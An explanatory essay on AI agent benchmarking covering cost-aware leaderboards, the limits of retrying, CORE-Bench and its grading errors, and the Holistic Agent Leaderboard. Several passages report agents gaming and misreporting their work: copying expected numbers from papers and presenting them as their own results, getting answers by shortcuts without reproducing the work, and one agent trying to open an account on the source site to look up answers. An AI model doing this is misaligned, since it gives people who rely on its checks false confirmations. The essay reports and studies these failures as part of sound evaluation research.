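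Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because of the copying. The Decoder reports that this change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 points to 76 and moved it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73.

### A repaired version

Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026. According to Morph, it has 642 public tasks, and the developers' own fixes pass on all of them. Agents work offline, and the tests run afterwards in a separate, clean container.

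The new version has only 89 fewer tasks than the old one, although OpenAI had judged at least 200 to be broken. Scale must have repaired the others or disagreed with OpenAI about them. Outsiders can't compare the two lists because OpenAI hasn't released its own. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish this kind of record, including any audit results, unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a separate score for the cleanest tasks.

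## AI Agents That Matter: cost, overfitting and reproducibility

A leaderboard can mislead even when all of its tests are sound. In *AI Agents That Matter*, released in July 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that agent rankings left out cost, rewarded tricks that work only on the benchmark, and contained many errors. The authors were all at Princeton, most of them at CITP. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in a journal in May 2025, with a survey of 33 benchmarks instead of 17 and softer wording on a few points.

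### Simple retries against published agents

An agent that calls its model many times may score well simply because it gets more chances. AlphaCode, a system for contest programming, solved almost no problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A record score therefore doesn't show that an agent is well designed.

To find out how much the design contributes, the CITP researchers reran three agents that had public code and some of the highest reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Reflexion, which Narasimhan and Yao co-wrote, has the model explain why its code failed before it tries again. LDB has a model debug the code by following the program as it runs. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions. HumanEval's problem descriptions usually include a few example tests, which agents can run before they submit. Separate tests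 determine the score.

The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler strategies that use the same example tests. "Retry" asks GPT-4 again, up to five times in all, until its code passes. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 each time the code fails. The results are averages of five runs, and the costs are for all 164 problems at April 2024 prices:

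| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

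Warming did as well as the best version of LDB for well under half the price. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. A single attempt with GPT-4 beat both LATS and Reflexion. Kapoor and colleagues write that LDB costs over 50% more than warming, which is a slight overstatement because the version that debugs with GPT-3.5 cost slightly less than warming. They knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with any of these strategies on HumanEval, and none of the three agents' developers had reported cost as a main result.

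The researchers concluded that nobody had yet shown whether reflection and debugging help a model write code. That is fair for HumanEval, but the benchmark is a poor test of these methods because GPT-4 failed only about 17 of its 164 problems on the first attempt, which left more elaborate agents little to improve. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these designs might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. In the revised version, they changed a heading about such methods from "lack of evidence" to "lack of clarity". They also acknowledged OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which beat GPT-4o with retries and reflection even when both used the same amount of computing.

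### How to draw a Pareto frontier

Kapoor and colleagues want leaderboards to show cost and accuracy together, as a chart with a Pareto frontier. These five invented agents show how to draw one:

| Agent | Cost per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% |
| B | $2 | 45% |
| C | $5 | 70% |
| D | $6 | 60% |
| E | $20 | 72% |

On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, the frontier consists of the agents that no other agent beats on both. D is excluded because C is cheaper and more accurate. The other four remain, including E, which costs four times as much as C for two more points of accuracy. The frontier shows a buyer how much those points cost, but not whether they are worth the money.

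The CITP researchers then remove B, because randomly sending three quarters of tasks to A and the rest to C would solve 47.5% of them instead of 45%, at the same average cost of $2 per task. In the HumanEval results, GPT-4 with one attempt also drops out, because a mix of escalation and warming would score about 91% at the same total cost of $1.93.

### Falling prices and unlimited budgets

Falling prices can soon make a cost chart out of date. Kapoor and colleagues say how much this matters depends on who is reading it. Researchers testing whether a new training method works should avoid dollar prices and compare models by something stable, such as the amount of computing used to train them. Buyers need current prices, so evaluators should also publish the number of tokens each agent read and wrote. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at current prices, and the group built a small web page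 that does so.

This works for agents that have already run, but old token counts don't reliably predict what the same design will cost with another model. The group repeated its HumanEval comparison with the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, partly to check for contamination. LDB with GPT-4 cost 2.4 times as much as the warming baseline, close to the earlier 2.6, but LATS rose from 55 times as much to 93 times. The ranking did not change, but anyone using the old ratio would have badly underestimated the cost of LATS.

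A safety evaluator testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack may instead object that they need to know what it can do at any price, because a rich attacker may pay a great deal for one success. Kapoor and colleagues reply that safety benchmarks should report costs too, since a dangerous ability that is expensive today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use.

*AI Agents That Matter* is right that evaluations should report costs, but that doesn't justify a low spending limit. Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Pro more than doubled after Scale AI removed its cost limit, so a safety evaluator who had stopped at $2 would have seriously underestimated the model. No one can test what a model could do with unlimited spending, though, because AlphaCode was still improving after a million retries. The sensible course for a safety evaluator is to spend as much as a serious attacker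 might, publish the whole curve of score against spending, and say whether it was still rising at the end.

### Optimising cost and accuracy together

Developers who measure cost can also try to reduce it. The CITP researchers tested this on HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset from the ReAct experiments. They used DSPy, a framework that automatically picks worked examples to put in a prompt. More examples often help the model, but they add tokens to the prompt, which raises the cost of every question.

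DSPy's standard methods optimize prompts only for accuracy and include up to eight examples. The researchers' version looked for prompts that were both accurate and short. It varied the number and choice of examples, the temperature, and whether to include formatting instructions. The researchers used 100 questions to optimize the prompts and a separate 200 to test them. An agent succeeded if it found all the Wikipedia passages needed for the answer, so the test measured retrieval more than answering.

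| Prompt | GPT-3.5: success | GPT-3.5: cost per 100 questions | Llama-3 70B: success | Llama-3 70B: cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or format instructions | 43.6% | $0.10 | 44.8% | $0.19 |
| Format instructions only | 37.7% | $0.07 | 52.7% | $0.11 |
| DSPy, basic method | 47.0% | $0.38 | 62.2% | $0.66 |
| DSPy, random search | 49.5% | $0.38 | 61.7% | $0.64 |
| Joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.17 | 60.1% | $0.37 |

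Joint optimisation cut the running cost by more than half for GPT-3.5 and by about two fifths for Llama, while keeping success rates similar. The search cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama, while DSPy's basic method cost about three cents to set up. The joint version therefore becomes cheaper overall after roughly 1,300 questions, which is very few for a commercial product.

The sums are tiny and the search was crude, as the researchers admit. The result mainly shows that DSPy's standard prompts were longer than necessary, not that a clever prompt can always make up for a weaker model. The revised paper reports that the optimised Llama agent roughly matched GPT-4 at less than half the cost, but no prompt brought GPT-3.5 up to Llama's level.

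### Tests for model developers and tests for buyers

NovelQA is a benchmark that tests how well models handle very long inputs. It has about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, some more than a million words long. To save money, each prompt contains a whole novel followed by all the questions about it.

Kapoor and colleagues compared this method with retrieval, in which a program finds ten short passages that seem relevant to a question and shows the model only those. With GPT-4, accuracy was 67.8% for whole novels and 67.9% for retrieval. The full benchmark cost $99.80 with whole novels and $52.80 with retrieval, so retrieval looks about half as expensive.

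Real readers ask one question at a time, and without retrieval the model would have to reread the novel for each question. The first question about a novel costs about 5 cents with retrieval and $1.12 without it, or 22 times as much. Each later question costs only 2 cents with retrieval, because the program has already indexed the text, which raises the ratio to about 50. A company that chose its book chatbot from the NovelQA ranking could end up with a design that costs far more than necessary. The researchers could afford to run this experiment only once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

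NovelQA works well for model developers who want to test how models handle long inputs, and its developers never claimed that it was suitable for choosing products. Buyers use such rankings anyway because they have nothing better. Kapoor and colleagues want separate tests for buyers, or at least separate versions of the same test.

"AI Agents That Matter" also warns buyers about substitutes for price. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that compared models by their active parameters, the ones a model uses to process each token. An older model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared on the chart to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for the Mixtral model.

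Most agent benchmarks allow no human help, but users can point out a mistake or refuse to approve an action. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A score from an unaided run can therefore greatly understate how useful an agent is to someone willing to supervise it.

### Four levels of generality

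Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer who can see them can build the answers into the agent. A program that looked up each task in a list of stored answers would score 100%. The standard protection is a holdout set of tasks that developers never see, preferably kept secret.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the holdout must match what the benchmark claims to measure. The more general the claim, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. They sorted 33 benchmarks into four levels and counted how many had, or at least planned, a suitable holdout:

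| Level | Example of what the agent should do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solve school maths problems of one kind | More problems of that kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Fix GitHub issues, even in unfamiliar projects | Examples that differ from the public ones | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Do any task on the web | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
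| Fully general | Browse the web and control a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had an adequate holdout, and 17 had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. WebShop passed because Yao and colleagues had also tested their agents on the real Amazon site. SWE-bench failed because its held-out repositories were too similar to the others, and the Princeton researchers suggested adding projects in languages other than Python. They held their own benchmark, CORE-Bench, to the same strict standard.

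The counts depend heavily on the level of generality that the researchers assigned to each benchmark, which they admit they often had to guess. ALFWorld, the household game, failed as a domain-general test because its hidden rooms involve the same six types of chore as the public ones, but it would have passed as a task-specific test. If experts can't tell from a paper what a benchmark is supposed to measure, a buyer is unlikely to be able to interpret its scores.

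### The agent that knew the websites

WebArena shows what can happen without a holdout. It has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. One task is to find all the US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls. In 2024 the top agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

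STeP's developers wrote instructions for particular kinds of WebArena task. Several tasks involve opening a Reddit user's profile, for example, so STeP contains a rule that adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. The rule would stop working if Reddit changed the format of its addresses. An agent may need dozens of such rules in one task. If each rule works 99% of the time, a task that uses 20 of them succeeds only about 82% of the time.

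STeP's developers wanted to show how an agent could combine ready-made routines for tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues say the design makes sense for that purpose. But anyone who reads the WebArena leaderboard as a measure of general web skills will be misled. The researchers blame the benchmark's lack of a holdout set, because its designers can block a shortcut once, while outsiders would have to inspect every agent for it. They predict that STeP's score would be "drastically lower" on unfamiliar websites, which seems very likely, although they didn't test it.

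### Errors in the published scores

When the CITP researchers reran the HumanEval agents, most of the scores came out lower than their developers had reported:

| Agent | Reported | Average of five new runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
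| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| GPT-4 alone, in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

The last row may be the most damaging. LDB's developers reported 75.0% for plain GPT-4, which made their agent look like a large improvement. Even the older GPT-4 from June 2023 scored 86.5% in the group's tests, so a different model version probably doesn't explain the difference.

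Some of the trouble started with HumanEval, where three of the 164 problems have no example tests. This doesn't affect a model that answers once, but an agent that needs tests to check its work can't proceed. Reflexion left out those three problems without saying so, LATS left out the same three and one more, and LDB wrote the missing tests. The public leaderboard ranked all these scores together. Leaving out three problems can't change a score by more than about two points, but other mistakes were larger. LATS ran only some of the official tests on certain problems, which raised its accuracy by about three points. LDB's developers thought their starting code came from GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 had written it.

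WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row gets blocked through no fault of its own. This affected 30 of STeP's 129 Reddit tasks. In one of them, STeP had to ask where new drivers could practise in Pittsburgh. It saw a message telling it to wait before posting again, correctly concluded that it couldn't finish, and stopped, but the scoring program recorded a success.

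The errors pushed scores in both directions, since the posting limit lowered STeP's score and the faulty scoring raised it. On HumanEval, though, the overall pattern favoured the new agents, because five of their six scores fell in the reruns while the plain model's score rose. This is what one would expect if researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

Cost makes such errors harder to catch. With a limit of $4 per task, running SWE-agent once on all of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, so few teams repeat their runs or report a margin of error. Kapoor and colleagues mostly blame the lack of common standards. The developers they criticised had shared their code, and several, including Narasimhan, commented on a draft. Kapoor's group called for a shared evaluation framework and later built one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

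### Retrying against imperfect tests

The success of simple retries raised the hope that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying until its code passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *Inference Scaling fLaws* why this has a limit. Wrong code sometimes passes the tests, as it did in SWE-bench, and more attempts create more chances for this to happen.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. The tests reject the other 75%, and the model tries again. Since it stops at the first program that passes, the chance that it ends with a correct one is

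$$0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.75^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.05} = 0.8$$

After five attempts, the model has a correct program 61% of the time, a wrong one 15% of the time, and none the other 24% of the time. With unlimited attempts, it ends up with a correct program 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A stronger model that gets the problem right 85% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate, however much computing the weaker one uses.

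To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests, then used much larger sets of extra tests to check which of those programs were correct. For a task that asked for only the positive numbers in a list, a model called CodeGen wrote a program that also rounded every number down to a whole number. The program passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

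Weaker models produced more of these false successes. Many of them couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited retries. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as having variable names that didn't follow instructions.

Retrying gets riskier as it goes on, because the model solves most easy problems quickly and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those figures give the following chances for each new attempt, assuming that the tests rejected all the earlier ones:

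| Attempt | Problem is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice as great, it should stop after one. In the actual experiment, with a wrong program counted as four times as harmful as a correct one was useful, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. When errors counted for less, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why the models differed. They also don't know how harmful a wrong program is in real use, which depends on what the program is for.

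Other researchers have found similar limits and ways around them. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested searches guided by an imperfect checker on maths problems. Guided search did better than unguided sampling at first, but worse once there were enough samples. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, by contrast, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro produce many answers and check them itself. Its results kept improving until it overtook o1-Preview, a newer reasoning model.

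These findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues also used more computing for checking. The 80% limit applies only while the tests stay the same. If better tests cut the chance of accepting a wrong program from 5% to 1%, the limit rises to about 95%. A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, removes this limit.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, the retitled 2026 conference version of the paper, says that its results weaken the group's earlier case for retrying. The scores for retry and warming came from HumanEval's ordinary tests, which turned out to be too lenient, so some of the programs behind warming's 93.2% were probably wrong. Some of the competing agents' programs were probably wrong too, so the finding that those agents cost more for no clear gain still stands.

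## CORE-Bench: reproducing published research

Two months after *AI Agents That Matter*, the same five researchers released *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether agents could reproduce published research by running the original code on the original data. This is much easier than replicating a study. Replication means doing the experiments again, possibly with new human subjects, as the group explained in *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*

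People often fail to reproduce published research, even when they have the code and data. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine learning papers that came with both. Authors often don't record which software versions they used, and old packages may not run on newer machines.

Checking a paper in this way can take hours, so the group looked for papers whose code was likely to work. It found them on CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit code and data along with a working software environment. From 5,090 deposits, the group chose 90 papers: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. The code had to be in Python or R, finish in under 45 minutes and give similar results each time.

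The researchers ran the code for each paper and wrote one to eight questions about the output. One question asks for a neural network's accuracy after a certain amount of training, and another for a correlation shown in a plot of kitchen air quality. The agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass the task. Half of the papers were for developing agents and the other half for testing them.

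### Three levels of difficulty

Each paper supplies three tasks with the same questions but different amounts of help, for a total of 270 tasks. On Easy, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. On Medium, it gets a Dockerfile, which specifies how to recreate the software environment, and instructions for using it. On Hard, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install everything and work out what to run.

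Some programs use random numbers, so their results vary. This affects 17 of the 181 questions. To allow for it, the researchers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time:

$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

The mean of the n runs is x̄, their standard deviation is s, and t is a factor that widens the range when there are few runs (about 4.3 for three runs). If three runs give accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, s is one percentage point and the marking program accepts anything from about 76% to 86%. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the program accepts only that number.

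The first agents were AutoGPT and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that the group adapted in a few days. CORE-Agent had extra hints in its prompt, such as to install the necessary packages before running anything, and a check that the answer file had the right format. These are the results with GPT-4o on the test papers:

| Level | AutoGPT | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Medium | 37.8% | 57.8% |
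| Hard | 6.7% | 21.5% |

CORE-Agent did almost as well on Medium as on Easy, so setting up the environment was a bigger obstacle than running code in a ready-made one. In one Hard task, the agent installed version 0.14.4 of a package, but the paper's code needed a feature from version 0.6. The agent realised that it needed an older version but couldn't find out which. It then tried to look up the paper on CodeOcean and searched for how to create an account there. The site didn't load in the agent's simple browser, and the group has since blocked access to the site.

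Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased CORE-Agent's score on the Hard development tasks only from 26% to 31%, because an agent that got stuck usually didn't recover when it was allowed to spend more.

### From 42.2% to 95.5%

By late 2025 the group was testing many models on the Hard level for its public leaderboard, using a version of CORE-Agent rebuilt on different software. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42.2% of the tasks, while the older Opus 4.1 solved 51.1%.

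Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and told the group that it did far better. The group spent three days checking his results. Its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists these scores for the four models tested in both scaffolds, with the best CORE-Agent result for each:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
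| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Each result is from a single run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's four-task lead with CORE-Agent could be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, at about half the cost.

Carlini had also found errors in the marking, which Kapoor described on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Where the three manual runs had agreed exactly, the marking program rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Some questions were ambiguous, and the program accepted only one of the reasonable readings. One task was impossible because its data was no longer online.

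The group removed the impossible task and marked eight of Opus 4.5's other answers as correct. Kapoor reported that the agent now failed only two of the remaining 44 tasks, which gives 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. (Adding eight passes to the original 35 would leave only one failure, a small discrepancy that the announcement doesn't explain.)

Kapoor said the group missed these errors because they were hard to see in 2024. The best agents then solved about a fifth of the Hard tasks, and many of the others got stuck on installation, before the details of the marking mattered. Opus 4.5 often reached correct answers by a slightly different method than the researchers expected, and the marking program was too strict to accept them. Kapoor concluded that people need to check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand, since agents often "fail" them because of faulty marking.

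That explains the marking errors better than it explains the choice of scaffold. The group had assumed that it could compare models fairly by running them in the same scaffold. Kapoor offered two guesses about why this had stopped working. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

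### A score that was too low

Opus 4.5's published score on CORE-Bench was 19 tasks, but a week or so later the same model passed 42. Sixteen of the extra passes came from changing the scaffold, and the other seven from correcting the grading. The published score was therefore too low, whereas critics of benchmarks, including the Princeton group, mostly worry that scores are too high.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation, like a low spending limit, can lead a safety evaluator to underestimate a model. CORE-Agent was a reasonable choice, since its designers had built it for this benchmark and it had beaten a general-purpose agent.

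Switching to the model developer's own scaffold doesn't reliably improve a model's results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage over a simple loop on METR's own tasks. Evaluators therefore have to try several scaffolds to find out what a model can do.

### Shortcuts the first review missed

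The December review concentrated on answers that the program had marked wrong. Checking only those answers can raise a score but never lower it. In June 2026 the group published a more thorough review, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which also examined answers marked correct. The group used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious behaviour and then checked the results by hand.

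They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In one, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the official answer was the lowest. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software uses its colours in a standard order. In another, the agent only had to count rows in a file that came with the code.

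The original marking was therefore sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. To correct both problems, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 89.7% of the resulting 39 tasks, so the low score of November 2025 had understated its ability, although 95.5% may have been slightly too high.

The new version, CORE-Bench v1.1, makes the scaffold question harder to answer:

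| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 51.3% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent, which doesn't fit the idea that the scaffold's instructions hold strong models back. Opus 4.5's disadvantage in CORE-Agent also shrank from 16 tasks to three. The tasks and the marking had both changed, so it's hard to tell how much of the original gap came from how the scaffold interacted with particular tasks.

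GPT-5.4, on the other hand, did terribly in CORE-Agent. In one task, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, the same model found out why the program was crashing, changed one setting and got the correct answer. For every task that GPT-5.4 failed in CORE-Agent, there was at least one other scaffold in which it passed.

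Even the version of a scaffold can affect results. GPT-5.1 did much worse in a newer release of Codex than in an older one, apparently because it ended its attempts sooner. In the newer release, it ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

### What "solved" leaves out

An agent that solves CORE-Bench can get unfamiliar research code running and find specific numbers in its output. This is a useful skill that the best agents mostly lacked in 2024. But the correct answers come from running the code, not from the paper, so if the code contains a mistake, an agent passes by reproducing it. The task doesn't require the agent to check whether the data are sound, the statistical method makes sense or the conclusion is true.

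Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing social science results from the data and a description of the methods, without the authors' code. An agent that writes its own analysis might expose a mistake in that code, but it can't check whether the data were reliable.

CORE-Bench also contains only papers that Siegel and colleagues had managed to reproduce. They saw no need to include others because they were testing whether agents could run code. But a journal that uses an agent to check submissions mainly wants to know which papers don't reproduce, and CORE-Bench can't measure how well an agent identifies those.

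*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when a result cannot be reproduced. Its own benchmark includes ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are missing. Given only the code and data, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex recognised all ten as impossible. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes copied the expected number from the paper and presented it as their own result. When the prompt also encouraged them to find results close to the published ones, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but when agents are used to check research, even an occasional invented confirmation is a worse failure than a crash.

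Alizadeh and colleagues also tested both agents on CORE-Bench's 28 social science papers. The agents answered every question correctly when they could see the titles and authors. When these were removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. The researchers conclude that the original set-up lets agents retrieve some answers instead of working them out. That may be true, but Codex's rate of failing to run the code also rose from zero to 16.7% of questions. Removing titles and names shouldn't stop code from running, so either Codex had been getting those answers without running it, or the removal damaged some of the files.

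### Testing agents on real papers

When Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, he said the group would open a private set of papers it had held back until an agent passed 80%. The group also planned to test agents on ordinary research papers at a large scale.

The June 2026 study tested agents on 19 more tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Work on these tasks had begun alongside the original benchmark. Twelve versions of Codex scored between 84.2% and 100%, so the ability to reproduce published research wasn't limited to the original three fields.

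They also ran a small randomised experiment on 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. Five members of the team each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex and five without AI. The sessions without AI took about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help. In one of the others, it worked out that training all the models from scratch would take more than ten days and stopped to ask what to do.

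The agent made reproduction faster, but it's less clear that it made success more likely. The researchers matched the published result in 18 of the 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of the 25 without it, and five of the ten failures without it were due to the time limit. The participants were also authors of the study and knew when they were using the agent. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been unusually good.

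Kapoor proposed a test far larger than twenty papers, and others have started on one. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites an August 2026 report from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on reproducing 2,200 papers from one machine learning conference.

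## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the shared evaluation framework that the CITP group had called for in 2024. *About HAL* describes it as a third-party platform that compares agents on accuracy and cost. CORE-Bench is one of its nine benchmarks. The Princeton team worked with researchers from nine other universities and companies. Kapoor and colleagues released the main results in October 2025.

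Developers had already tested many of the same models on these benchmarks, but usually in different scaffolds. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold. Comparing published scores therefore often meant comparing scaffolds as well as models.

### One function, hundreds of machines

An evaluation harness is the program that gives an agent its tasks, collects the answers and scores them. Many benchmarks didn't come with a standard harness, and the Princeton researchers say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week.

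To use HAL's harness, a developer writes one Python function called `run`. The harness calls it with a task, and the function runs the agent and returns its answer. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need and the scoring rules. The same agent can therefore be tested on several benchmarks, and different models can run in the same scaffold.

For large evaluations, the harness runs each task in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud and deleted afterwards. The correct answers stay outside that machine. Hundreds of machines can run in parallel, which cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The harness also logs every call to a model and calculates the cost from the number of tokens.

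Other companies' services caused much of the trouble. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch aren't comparable. OpenRouter, which passes requests to other providers, could use a more heavily compressed copy of the same model for some calls than for others. If a provider rejected a request because of heavy traffic and the agent didn't retry, the task counted as a wrong answer.

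### 21,730 rollouts

The study tested nine models, with prices ranging from $0.40 per million tokens written (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to $75 (Claude Opus 4.1). It took 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per rollout. The table shows the average cost of running one agent through each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | $13 |
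| τ-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $49 |
| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | $79 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | $109 |
| AssistantBench | Answers questions that need long web searches | $120 |
| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | $203 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes GitHub issues | $326 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | $368 |
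| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | $452 |

The group also considered cybersecurity benchmarks but found them too difficult to connect to the harness. Their absence is a serious gap for the safety researchers among HAL's intended users, since hacking is one of the abilities they worry about most.

Models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. Kapoor and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average across pairs of benchmarks was 0.46. SWE-bench agreed fairly well with CORE-Bench (0.77) but hardly at all with USACO (0.09), although SWE-bench and USACO both test coding. These figures are rough because they come from about a dozen model settings, but they are a good reason not to treat one coding score as a measure of general coding ability.

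### The costliest model

The most expensive model, Opus 4.1, reached the Pareto frontier on only one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini (low effort) each reached it on four. But an agent can be on the frontier without being very useful. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it by solving one of 65 problems at very low cost.

High prices explain part of Opus 4.1's poor results. When the researchers counted tokens instead of dollars, the model reached the frontier on three of the eight benchmarks it ran on.

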